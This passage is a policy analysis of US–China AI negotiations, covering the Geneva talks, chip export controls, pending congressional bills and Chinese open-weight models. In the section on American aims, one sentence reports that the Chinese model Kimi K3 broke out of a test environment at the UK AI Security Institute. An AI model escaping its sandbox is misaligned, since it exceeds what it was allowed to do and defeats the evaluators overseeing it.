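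An American official also ruled out a subject before the meeting, saying that policies protecting US technology were not up for discussion, according to the South China Morning Post (2024). Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, calls the talks "shambolic" in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). He blames poor preparation, which let the delegations arrive with different ideas of the agenda.

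The Geneva talks therefore reveal little about what China would want in exchange for restraint, because the two sides never discussed how many chips the United States might trade for which commitments. Beijing apparently wanted Washington to lift its controls before detailed discussion began. Washington could easily refuse, since it would have given up something lasting in return for a conversation.

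The demand didn't cover every AI issue. The chip controls were still in force when Xi Jinping accepted the November 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons, though Sullivan says it took more than a year to negotiate. One obstacle was that Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, so by agreeing, China would visibly depart from its partner's position.

### Chinese distrust of a stronger partner

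Tong Zhao, a nuclear arms control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, tells The Economist that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior power. The Economist connects this to the "unequal treaties" of the 19th century, in which foreign powers that had defeated or threatened China forced it to open ports and give up territory. Chinese officials are wary of any deal that might slow the country's development or lock it into second place. Beijing makes a similar argument about nuclear weapons, and has declined to join American and Russian limits while its arsenal is much smaller than theirs.

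Some in China also suspect that American laboratories raise safety concerns to control how the technology develops, or that requests for safety data are a ruse to obtain Chinese secrets. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing naturally views any American proposal for limits "as being a trap". This suspicion is understandable, since the American government was restricting the chips that Chinese laboratories needed when it proposed safety talks in 2024.

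*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, argues that American policy has blocked progress on an international safety regime and will keep doing so, because such a regime needs China. China's agreement to an AI dialogue in September 2026, while the main chip controls remained, partly contradicts this. But a dialogue is much less than a regime, and the essay could still be right about binding rules.

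A simpler explanation for Geneva is that Chinese officials weren't very worried about AI in 2024. Sullivan says they cared less than Americans about artificial general intelligence and regarded loss of control as rather abstract. Daniel Remler, who took part in the talks for the State Department, doubts that this indifference was real. He says Chinese technologists follow American AI closely, and that Claude Mythos impressed many of them "to the point of despair". Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but considered it too good at finding security flaws to release publicly.

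If China was reluctant to accept limits because it was behind, it should become more willing as it catches up. If it was reluctant because it saw little danger, more dangerous models should make it more willing even if the gap stays the same. By 2026 China had narrowed the gap and models had become more dangerous, so its softer position fits either explanation. Center says that more Chinese researchers now take the risks seriously and that having several capable models has given China confidence.

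### American arguments for keeping the lead

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), an interview from the Beijing summit in May, that the two countries could have "wholesome discussions" because the United States was ahead. He doubted they would be having the same discussions if China had the lead.

The history doesn't fit this very well, because the United States was also ahead in 2024 and the Geneva talks made no progress. Center gives almost the opposite explanation, that China grew more confident as its own models improved. Bessent could reply that a lead is necessary but not sufficient for talks, though nobody can test that while the United States remains ahead.

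His argument also restricts what Washington can offer. If the lead makes talks possible, an agreement that closed the gap would remove the reason for talking. Bessent also said in September that if China pulled away in AI, "then nothing else would matter", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (2026). An official who means this literally would refuse any limit that might let China overtake the United States, whatever China offered in return.

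Bessent was more measured on 10 November 2026, when he addressed the National Committee on US–China Relations, a New York nonprofit. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the two countries to "harbor no illusions" about their differences while they worked to reduce shared risks. He expected them to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue he outlined includes no commitment to slow AI development. President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*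 (2026).

Other Americans think the lead makes talks unnecessary or even harmful. Aalok Mehta of CSIS said in May 2026 that formal talks on AI governance had almost no support among US policymakers, who believed the winner of the race would take everything. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that talks would probably involve the theft of intellectual property.

Chinese strategists fear signing an agreement because China is behind, and Americans worry that Beijing uses its weaker position to get better terms. The Los Angeles Times gives two precedents, China's entry into the World Trade Organization and its cybersecurity negotiations with the Obama administration. Washington came to believe that both agreements had disadvantaged American companies. Some people at Anthropic, which favours diplomacy, fear that Beijing could do the same in AI.

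Sullivan thinks the United States should negotiate and compete at the same time. In October 2026 he estimated the American lead at about six months and warned against staying ahead at the expense of safety, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). If his estimate is right, the lead isn't very secure, which makes the argument that a secure lead makes talks unnecessary much weaker.

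### Freezes and ceilings

The form of a limit determines which side has more reason to object. If the gap is Sullivan's six months and both countries stop developing new models on the same day, China stays six months behind for as long as the agreement lasts. A weaker power that won't accept permanent inferiority will reject such a freeze. A common ceiling at the level American laboratories have already reached would let China catch up, so a stronger power that won't give up its lead will reject it.

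Negotiators could compromise on a lower ceiling for China that leaves the United States three months ahead. But China would want compensation for the lower limit, as the Soviet Union did for its inferior technology in SALT I. The obvious compensation is access to chips, which Chinese officials asked for in Geneva, but that would also make it easier for China to exceed its ceiling.

A country that is behind might still accept a freeze if it expected the gap to grow. Remler says some leaders of Chinese laboratories have admitted that they may never catch up. Chinese diplomats have suggested pausing AI development, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, joined a call in April 2026 for global efforts to regulate AI and even slow it down. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, thinks such statements are performative. China risks little by making them while Washington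 opposes a pause.

China would do even better if the United States slowed down alone. Center suggests that when American executives call their own systems unsafe, Beijing may see a chance to let the Americans deal with the problem while Chinese companies sell their models abroad. American AI companies' push in September 2026 for a global slowdown was poorly received in China, according to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*.

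If China caught up, the dispute over whether to agree to a freeze or a common ceiling would end, because the two are equivalent when the sides are level. The drawback of waiting for parity is that, in Gan's model, closer rivals have less time to respond to cheating.

### Agreements that don't need parity

A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons restricts the leader and the follower about equally, and neither has to slow its research. Several analysts want the two governments to look for more agreements of this kind. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) rejects any exchange of chips for safety commitments and any grand bargain to end the competition. He proposes that the two sides discuss how to test models for extreme risks, such as how to organise the teams that try to make a model misbehave. They would not share specialised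 biological knowledge or the prompts that draw out sensitive data.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose that the two countries exchange technical practices without negotiating. They would exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models from the exchange.

Even talks on a narrow subject can favour one side. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University notes that it's hard to separate data for monitoring safety from information that helps developers build models. The country that is behind may therefore learn more from an exchange than the one that is ahead. The two could avoid some of this imbalance by agreeing on common measures of dangerous behaviour and each keeping its own results private, but then neither would know how the other's models had performed.

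Bessent said in May that the purpose of the talks was to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals. That would put more of the burden on China, because most Chinese models are open-weight. MacCarthy and Schonander exclude open-source policy, which avoids that dispute but also removes one of the main ways to deal with the danger. Agreements generally don't require parity as long as they leave alone the capabilities in which the two sides are unequal, but a limit on training would affect those capabilities.

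### What the unofficial dialogues have found

Former officials and scholars from the two countries also meet without representing their governments, which diplomats call Track Two dialogue. Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run one on AI and national security for seven years. R. David Edelman, who takes part, says it rests on mutual interest rather than mutual trust. Participants can explore ideas that either government is free to disown.

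Some of these ideas reach official talks. Sarah Beran, who handled China policy in the Biden White House, says American officials used unofficial meetings to suggest ways to resume military contacts, which had broken down in 2022, and then negotiated formally. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, says years of quiet dialogue made the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons possible.

Participants find the most common ground on threats from outside both governments. Edelman says Chinese interlocutors worry that terrorists could use AI to make biological weapons, and Hass names cyberattacks on critical infrastructure as another promising subject. Shanahan has noticed his Chinese counterparts talking differently about being behind. In his paraphrase, they now say they know they are "not at parity in some of these areas" but that AI is too important not to discuss. This is probably the best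 sign that being behind need not stop China from talking, although Shanahan doesn't say his counterparts would accept limits.

In talks between the two sides, Americans tend to raise cyberattacks and loss of control, while the Chinese think more about the stability of their political system and making their own hardware. The Economist adds that the technical experts needed to align standards are often absent. Scott Kennedy, a participant in a CSIS dialogue, says the meetings can identify each side's red lines and gain time but can't replace leadership from governments.

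These accounts come mainly from Americans who believe in the meetings, so there is some reason to discount their optimism. But even they don't describe either government as ready to restrict its own laboratories. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) likewise think in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that the two countries have plenty to talk about but aren't ready to slow down.

### How much the statements reveal

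Public positions have been a poor guide to whether the two governments would talk. Bessent said at an event hosted by Breitbart, a right-wing news site, that nothing else would matter. Less than two weeks later, he discussed AI safety with a Chinese vice-premier. China reportedly insisted on including chips in 2024, then joined a dialogue in 2026 that left them out, according to the American account. Both governments also have reason to sound tougher than they are, to strengthen their bargaining positions.

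China may also have joined the AI dialogue partly because of chips. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that Beijing needs to stop a spiral of new export controls and sees Trump as its best option. If so, Beijing's friendly statements about AI safety may reflect its need to stay on good terms with Trump more than its willingness to limit AI.

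Private remarks are only slightly better evidence than public ones. Sullivan believes that Xi and Foreign Minister Wang Yi recognised in private that AI required some cooperation, though with less urgency than the Americans felt. But they were speaking to American negotiators, so they had reason to choose their words carefully in private too.

An offer would be better evidence of a government's intentions if carrying it out meant giving something up, because a government that was bluffing would risk having the offer accepted. China could offer to let inspectors into one large data centre, for example, or the United States could offer to delay a specific model if China delayed one of its own.

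## The dispute over making chip export controls negotiable

An offer to sell China better chips would test what Beijing is willing to give in return, but Americans disagree about whether a president should ever make that offer. Some want chip controls kept out of every negotiation. Others would loosen them in return for commitments on AI and security, or for concessions on minerals and trade. A third group would sell the chips even if China offered nothing, because they think sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. In early December 2026, Congress was close to settling part of this dispute by law.

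### Keeping controls out of every deal

If a chip helps the Chinese military find targets, Chinese purchases of American soybeans don't change that. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) draws on a Georgetown University study of thousands of Chinese military procurement documents. In them, the military requests AI for drone swarms, targeting and planning, and repeatedly mentions DeepSeek, which trains its models on American hardware. Bresnick concedes that some military uses, such as recognising objects in images, don't need advanced chips, and he sees the controls as a way to gain time.

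Negotiating over export controls may also make them less useful later. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* argues that when Washington gives up a measure it had called essential to national security, allies and rivals have good reason to doubt the next one. The short American ban on chip-design software in 2025 also did lasting harm, because Beijing moved money to Chinese software companies during the ban and stayed just as keen to replace American software after it ended.

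One concession can also invite demands for another. Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* points out that American negotiators traditionally refused to discuss these controls. Now that the Americans have discussed them, Chinese negotiators are likely to ask for more concessions. Before talks in Stockholm in the summer of 2025, the Trump administration reportedly froze new controls to avoid disrupting the negotiations.

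The chip sales fit this warning only partly. In about five months, Washington went from allowing the H20 to allowing the H200, which does more than six times as much arithmetic. But Beijing was discouraging purchases of the H20 at the time, so the pressure for a better chip probably came more from Nvidia than from Beijing. President Trump has also repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200.

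Some controls never had much to do with security, which is a harder problem for this view. In 2025, for example, Washington restricted exports of ethane, which is used to make plastics and is easy for buyers to get elsewhere. Just Security therefore separates foundational controls, which protect long-term security, from transactional ones, which a government imposes to gain leverage. It calls for Washington to say publicly which controls are not negotiable.

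The H20 ban shows how easily officials can make a non-negotiable control negotiable. According to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told senators in June 2025 that Washington was not trading chips for minerals. Weeks later, officials claimed they had always meant the H20 ban as a bargaining chip. A published list of non-negotiable controls would reassure allies only if they believed the next negotiator would respect it.

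CSIS accepts some kinds of negotiation. It proposes talks on common rules for export controls, such as when a government may add a product or company to its lists and how far its rules apply abroad. It also says that Washington used to adjust controls when an adversary's behaviour changed, a precedent that people who would trade chips for better behaviour could cite.

### Chips for commitments on AI and security

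Just Security's *Trump's Chip Strategy Needs Recalibration* says that Trump's instinct to use chips as leverage "isn't wrong", but that advanced chips are too important to exchange for soybeans or help with fentanyl. It doesn't say which security commitments would justify trading them. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* comes closer to a proposal, since it proposes offering the benefits of AI to countries that accept safety rules.

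The argument for this kind of trade is that what China gives in return reduces the danger the sale creates. If Washington worries about what China will do with 100,000 chips, a promise to keep them in one inspected data centre addresses that worry in a way that a shipment of magnets does not. A senator could also judge such a deal by asking only whether the United States is safer with both the chip sale and the inspections than with neither.

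But China would have to keep its promise after the chips arrive. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that the conditions on H200 licenses are difficult to audit and enforce once the chips are in China. China has also made some AI commitments without getting chips in return, including the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. These commitments suggest that an American negotiator should avoid trading chips for promises that China would make anyway, though they were easy to make and don't show that China would accept inspections without getting something in return.

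It is also hard to say what counts as a security commitment. American weapons makers need Chinese rare earths, so a president could call a minerals deal a security deal and be partly right.

### Chips for minerals and trade

The Trump administration has come closest to treating chips as goods to trade for minerals. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the return of the H20 as such a trade. The need for minerals is urgent, whereas the benefit of withholding one older chip is uncertain and distant. A president who can offer chips also has more ways to end a mineral cutoff. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, defended this freedom in January 2026. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that he endorsed a post saying that a bill giving Congress a veto over chip licenses "handicaps" Trump's ability to position the country against China.

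Supporters of trading can add that leverage is worthless if it is never used. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) partly supports them by arguing that smuggling and better algorithms make chips a poor long-term chokepoint. But Chatham House concludes that chips are therefore a weak bargaining tool. It would prefer that allied governments combine limits on large-scale computing with checks on who uses frontier models and for what.

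Export controls also slow Chinese laboratories each year they are in force, so they are useful even if Washington never trades them away. The prospect of losing access to other American goods may discourage Beijing from cutting off minerals. If Huawei keeps falling further behind Nvidia, as Epoch AI expects, Washington also has less reason to hurry into a trade.

China may not be willing to make concessions for the chips, either. *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (Burnham, 2025) argues that Washington got little in return for allowing H200 sales and that China doesn't even want the chip. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that Beijing can approve imports selectively, or make companies buy Chinese chips as a condition of importing. If Washington licenses exports, Beijing can therefore let in enough Nvidia chips to help its best laboratories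 and refuse the rest to protect Huawei.

Beijing also won't concede much for chip access it expects to get anyway. Suppose access to a chip is worth 10 to Beijing (an invented figure), and Beijing sees a 70% chance that Washington will allow the sale without a deal. Beijing can then expect 7 without conceding anything, so it should offer concessions worth no more than 3. If the chance were 10%, it should offer up to 9. Each sale that Washington allows without a Chinese concession therefore reduces what Beijing will concede for the next one.

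Washington could impose more controls to get more in a trade, but these may be hard to give up. Robert Bresler and Robert Gray studied this problem in *The Bargaining Chip and SALT* (1977). During the strategic arms talks, American officials argued that the country should build new weapons partly as bargaining chips. Once a weapon had supporters in the military, industry and Congress, trading it away became difficult. In a well-known case, Henry Kissinger promoted the cruise missile in 1973 partly as something to bargain with, but the Pentagon came to want it for its own sake.

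Some weapons were traded. The Nixon administration also defended its Safeguard missile defence as a bargaining chip, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty then tightly restricted such systems. Safeguard had less support at home to begin with, having survived in the Senate by a single vote in 1969.

An export control can quickly gain supporters in Congress, even though no factory or workforce depends on it. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on rented compute, for example, is a regulation, so the administration could soften it in exchange for a Chinese concession. But a bill before Congress contains similar restrictions, and if it passes, the president may no longer be able to trade them away.

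### Selling chips to keep China dependent

Nvidia and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argue that selling chips to China is good for the United States in itself. ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* bases this argument on economies of scale. Designing a chip costs a great deal before the first sale, so a company with more customers can spend more on the next design. Sales to China give American companies that money and deny Huawei the same advantage. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) accepts a ban on sales to the Chinese military but calls leaving the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease".

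ITIF would replace most of the controls with a waiting period. Chinese companies could order any new chip six or twelve months after its release, unless they were on a list of organisations that threaten American security. American customers would get the newest chips first, and Nvidia could stop designing weakened versions for China. But Nvidia releases new chips so often that Chinese laboratories would never be far behind in hardware. Epoch AI puts Huawei three to four years behind Nvidia, so the policy would give up most of the lead that the controls preserve.

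In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, which hurt the American industry. He warns that the same thing is happening with chips, pointing to Huawei's shipments of 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

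The comparison with satellites is imperfect because foreign companies could build good satellites without American parts, while Huawei still can't make chips as good as Nvidia's. Huawei's growth also has other causes. FDD (2025) notes that Beijing has been funding its chip industry since 2014, eight years before the main American controls. Bresnick adds that China knows Washington could cut it off again, so a period of open sales won't persuade it to stop building its own chips. Beijing has told data centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese companies.

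Nvidia's software may be its best asset for keeping customers. Chinese developers have years of code written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and find Huawei's alternative harder to use. Lutnick said the H20 sales would get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Rhodium reports that Huawei is working on software to run CUDA-based models on its own chips, which would make switching easier.

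Rhodium also finds a flaw in the idea of selling China better chips as Huawei improves. Under that policy, every Huawei advance leads Washington to relax its controls further, so supporting Huawei gets Beijing both better Chinese chips and better American ones.

For now, American sales might not take many customers from Huawei. Demand for AI chips in China exceeds supply by more than a million chips, so Huawei can probably sell almost everything it makes, and Nvidia's chips would mostly add to China's compute. ITIF's argument would be stronger if Chinese factories caught up with demand and the two companies had to compete for buyers.

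Nvidia also doesn't seem to need revenue from China to stay ahead. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that Nvidia's revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero, and Epoch AI still expects the company's advantage over Huawei to grow. Triolo takes a more moderate position in *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence*. He wants to keep the controls as a policy tool but define them more clearly and update their thresholds as the industry changes.

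Lutnick's two justifications for the H20 sales are also hard to reconcile. Beijing has no reason to trade minerals for chips that would trap China in dependence, and if the chips are valuable enough for Beijing to make that trade, giving them away wastes leverage. Both claims could be true only if China's leaders misunderstood their own interests or cared more about next year's compute than about later independence.

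### What a president can legally trade

American law gives the president wide freedom to bargain with chip controls, because the Commerce Department can allow or block most advanced chip exports without asking Congress. The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. CSIS says the act limits controls to genuine national security concerns or specific foreign policy aims, so a control imposed only for leverage, such as the one on ethane, fits it poorly. But the act exempts these decisions from most ordinary court review, so Congress is more likely than the courts to check them.

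The law is stricter about selling licenses for money. The Constitution bans taxes on exports, and the 2018 act forbids fees for submitting, processing or considering a license application. Just Security therefore says the deal requiring Nvidia and AMD to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China could face legal problems. The two companies had the most obvious reason to sue, but they had accepted the terms. Chatham House describes the government's 25% share for the H200 as a tariff, which may be easier to defend because it applies when Nvidia's chips enter the United States from Taiwan.

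These rules restrict payments to the American government, but they don't stop a president from easing a control in return for a Chinese promise about minerals or AI. If Congress writes a control into law, however, the president can't lift it alone unless the law allows it.

### The bills after the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take over in January. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* names several Republicans who had already broken with Trump over chips, including Senators Jim Banks and Pete Ricketts. The scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then gave both parties a reason to act. With Trump's help, Huang returned to his job after 11 days. On 1 December he admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s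 scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

Lawmakers want to attach three bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that authorises military spending. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman who had to agree, approved the plan on 3 December. Both chambers still had to pass the final text, and Trump had to sign it.

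| Bill | Main effect | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, lets Congress block licenses, restricts remote access | Approved for the final defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Requires a way to track advanced chips sent abroad | Approved for the final defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Presses allies to restrict chipmaking tools for China | Approved for the final defence bill |
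| Remote Access Security Act | Lets the Commerce Department regulate rented compute directly | Passed the House in January, not yet the Senate |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Pays whistleblowers 10–30% of fines for illegal exports | Passed the Senate, awaiting the House |

*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* gives the latest status of the legislation. Nvidia warned customers that the Remote Access Security Act could expose them to legal action if Chinese companies used their chips, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers over China's access*. The Commerce Department's November rule partly overlaps with the act by restricting the chips that data centres can receive. A narrower bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse, according to Prokerala's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

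The House passed its version of the defence bill by 219 votes to 206 in July, but the Senate failed to open debate on its own, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Still, Congress has passed such a bill every year for half a century. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of Brookings argues that Trump would have to sign it because he wants the military money.

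The White House had not endorsed the bills but was helping to shape them. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that it added the remote-access provisions to the AI Overwatch Act. Trump already opposes selling Blackwell chips to China, so the ban would mostly write his policy into law.

The power to block licenses may constrain a president less than it seems. Congress would have to pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto, and 34 senators are enough to sustain a veto. Congress has a similar power over arms sales. In 2019 it voted to stop several sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, Trump vetoed the resolutions, and the sales went ahead.

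The 18-month ban is a stronger limit, but temporary. If the bill became law in December 2026, the minimum period would end in June 2028. Until then, the president couldn't offer China Blackwell chips without a change in the law, but could still discuss what might happen afterwards. The ban would also convince Beijing that it wouldn't get the chips without making concessions, which should increase what it would concede when the period ended. By then, however, Blackwell will be an old design and Huawei's chips will have improved.

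### Controls that belong to allies

Much of the leverage over Chinese chipmaking comes from tools that the United States doesn't make. The Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron sell tools that China can't yet replace. *Trump's Chip Strategy Needs Recalibration* regards these tools as the real chokepoint, because they are impossible to smuggle and China needs them to make its own advanced chips. On this view, Washington could sell some chips at modest risk as long as the tool controls held.

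Washington can't trade away the controls on chipmaking tools on its own. If a president promised China an ASML machine, the Dutch government would still have to license the export. The United States has more power to add restrictions than to remove them. Under its foreign direct product rule, it claims authority over some foreign goods made with American technology, and it applied that authority to ASML's machines until the Dutch adopted comparable controls.

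The MATCH Act would use the same power again. As introduced, it gave allies 150 days to adopt similar restrictions or face American ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). Eastland reports that the later version still gives allies time to negotiate before American controls apply. It also lets companies service restricted machines already in China with American permission, instead of banning such servicing outright. The Dutch company ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, so the Netherlands would bear much of the cost.

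Allies have reason to worry that Washington will bargain away its own export controls while asking them to keep theirs. If the Netherlands gives up sales to China and the United States then licenses better Nvidia chips to China in return for minerals, ASML loses customers while American buyers get magnets. CSIS says that allies fear this kind of reversal. China can also retaliate against allies. After Beijing imposed export controls on Japan in January 2026, Chinese rare-earth shipments to Japan fell by 78% in two months.

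Rhodium describes how Huawei used two little-known Chinese companies to get processors from Taiwan's TSMC, which also makes Nvidia's chips. An American limit on Huawei therefore depends partly on how carefully TSMC checks its customers. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make advanced memory and run factories in China. In 2025 the Commerce Department was preparing to end the exemptions that let them and TSMC bring restricted American equipment into their Chinese factories without individual licenses.

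A bargain that covered only Nvidia's finished chips would need little from the Dutch and Japanese governments, but both would have to agree to one that promised China the means to make its own chips. They would presumably want something in return. Japan, for example, might ask for a share of any guaranteed mineral supply, since it has already lost shipments.

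## Chinese open-weight models as an object of bargaining

A president who was free to sell chips to China could ask for a promise about open-weight models in return. Such a promise might make Chinese AI less dangerous, because many leading Chinese developers publish their weights, and criminals can download them as easily as anyone else. Minerals, the more usual request, would not reduce that danger. In October 2026 Beijing proposed export rules that could give it a formal way to keep such a promise.

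### What a promise about releases would buy

Nobody can recall published weights, so a deal can cover only future models, and its value to Washington depends on what other developers publish. Suppose a Chinese company holds back a model in January and a developer elsewhere publishes an equally capable one in September. The deal has delayed the release of that capability by eight months, or not at all if an equally capable model was already available in January.

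A single holdout is enough to defeat such a deal. If ten companies could publish a model of the relevant strength, and each independently has a 95% chance of keeping the rules, the chance that all ten do so is about 60%. Beijing could raise that chance. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, has no doubt that the Chinese government can stop its companies from releasing weights, by law or by other means. He infers from the continued releases that officials haven't yet found the risk unacceptable.

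A breach would at least be easy to notice. Washington could learn of a public release within hours, whereas it might never discover a secret training run. But once the weights are out, it's too late to prevent the harm, and Washington can only withhold what it hasn't yet delivered. It would make sense to deliver in stages, for example one shipment of chips for each quarter without a forbidden release.

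Countries that conceded nothing would benefit too. If a Chinese company withholds a model that is good at hacking, hospitals in Japan, Brazil and China are all safer. Washington would be making concessions to China for something China also wants. The deal wouldn't protect the United States from the Chinese state, which could presumably still use a model that its developer kept private.

### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

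Chinese open-weight models are popular abroad, and not only with the price-conscious developers on OpenRouter. In a November Bloomberg report, Ding and Anderson say Alibaba's Qwen series has ranked among the world's most downloaded open-weight model families.

Companies give up revenue to get this reach. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says that publishing weights and designs won Chinese companies trust and brand recognition while they were still behind. Webster adds that the attention helps start-ups attract investors and staff, and that people who build on Qwen may later buy services from Chinese cloud companies.

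Webster's other reason is the shortage of chips. A company with few chips struggles to serve its users and train its next model at the same time. Publishing the weights lets others run the model on their own hardware. American export controls may therefore have encouraged the open releases that worry some American officials. If so, selling chips to China would give Chinese companies more reason to keep their models closed and charge for access. A trade of chips for fewer open releases would then partly enforce itself, unlike most of the trades considered so far.

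Webster concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control in AI and hasn't decided how to balance them. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers took this as a decision to back open-weight releases whatever the risks. Webster disagrees, because the next of Xi's four points was about keeping AI secure and controllable, and because the phrase about open source goes back to a 2017 government plan, written before modern language models existed.

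That seems right, but the speech still gives Xi more to lose from a deal. He has told other countries that China will share its technology. If he then agreed with Washington to share less of it, governments that rely on Chinese models would notice the reversal.

### Three American aims that need different deals

Keeping dangerous capabilities out of circulation is the aim that China is most likely to share. Ding and Anderson cite researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, who say hackers used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. They also report that Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute, though it didn't try to attack other companies' websites. A deal on this would have to name the abilities that a published model must not have, such as planning an attack on a power grid, but it could leave the rest of the open-weight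 market alone.

Some American companies would also like relief from cheap competitors, but price competition is a poor subject for a treaty. Suppose a closed American model costs $10 per million tokens and a hosted Chinese open-weight model costs $1 (invented figures). An American start-up that uses 10 billion tokens a year pays $10,000 for the Chinese model and would pay $100,000 for the American one. A deal that removed the Chinese model would move $90,000 a year from the start-up to its supplier. Ending open-weight releases might not remove the competition anyway, because a Chinese company can keep its weights private and still sell access at a low price.

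A ban on open releases wouldn't stop distillation, because a Chinese laboratory can train on an American model's answers without ever publishing the result. In February 2026 Anthropic, a competitor, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange had 1,000 tokens, that would be 16 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the 10 trillion in the earlier training example. Even that small amount can be useful, because developers use such answers late in training, when good examples matter more than volume.

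A deal on distillation would have to govern how Chinese laboratories use American models as customers. Beijing could promise to punish companies that use false accounts, and Washington could promise not to sanction them. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) lists potential US sanctions among the uncertainties facing the Chinese AI industry. A Chinese negotiator could reply that paying for a model's answers isn't theft, and that American developers have trained on other people's writing without asking. American companies can block suspicious accounts without Beijing's help, so they may prefer better detection to a promise they would struggle to check. But if Gan's model is roughly right about how much followers learn from leaders, slowing distillation would lengthen the response window, which could be worth more to Washington than fewer open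 releases.

### The draft export catalogue

In the summer of 2026, Chinese officials were already discussing limits on foreign access to China's best models. World Journal's *中國擬限制海外取得尖端AI模型 防關鍵技術外流* relays a Reuters report that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting closed models and some open-weight ones, including unreleased models. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026), the options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

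On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a license. Of the 23 that concern AI, the ministries would ban six from export and require licenses for 17, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

The licensed items include the core technology of large models, meaning the weights, important intermediate versions, source code, design and methods for faster training and inference. The draft has three thresholds for deciding which models are large or good enough to count:

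| Threshold | Chinese models above it in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ operations in training | No released model, on current estimates (the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵) |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Four, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max |
| A place in the world's top ten | Depends on the ranking |

ChinaTalk and the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal both read the rule as covering any model that meets at least one of the thresholds. The Straits Times instead describes it as covering models trained on "important data" that also have 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. Chinese regulators use "important data" to mean information that could endanger national security, the economy or public safety if it leaked. The first reading is more likely to be correct, because the law firm works through the draft's clauses and treats important data as a separate criterion with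 its own exceptions. For instance, the criterion doesn't apply if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of a model's training data and the developer meets further conditions.

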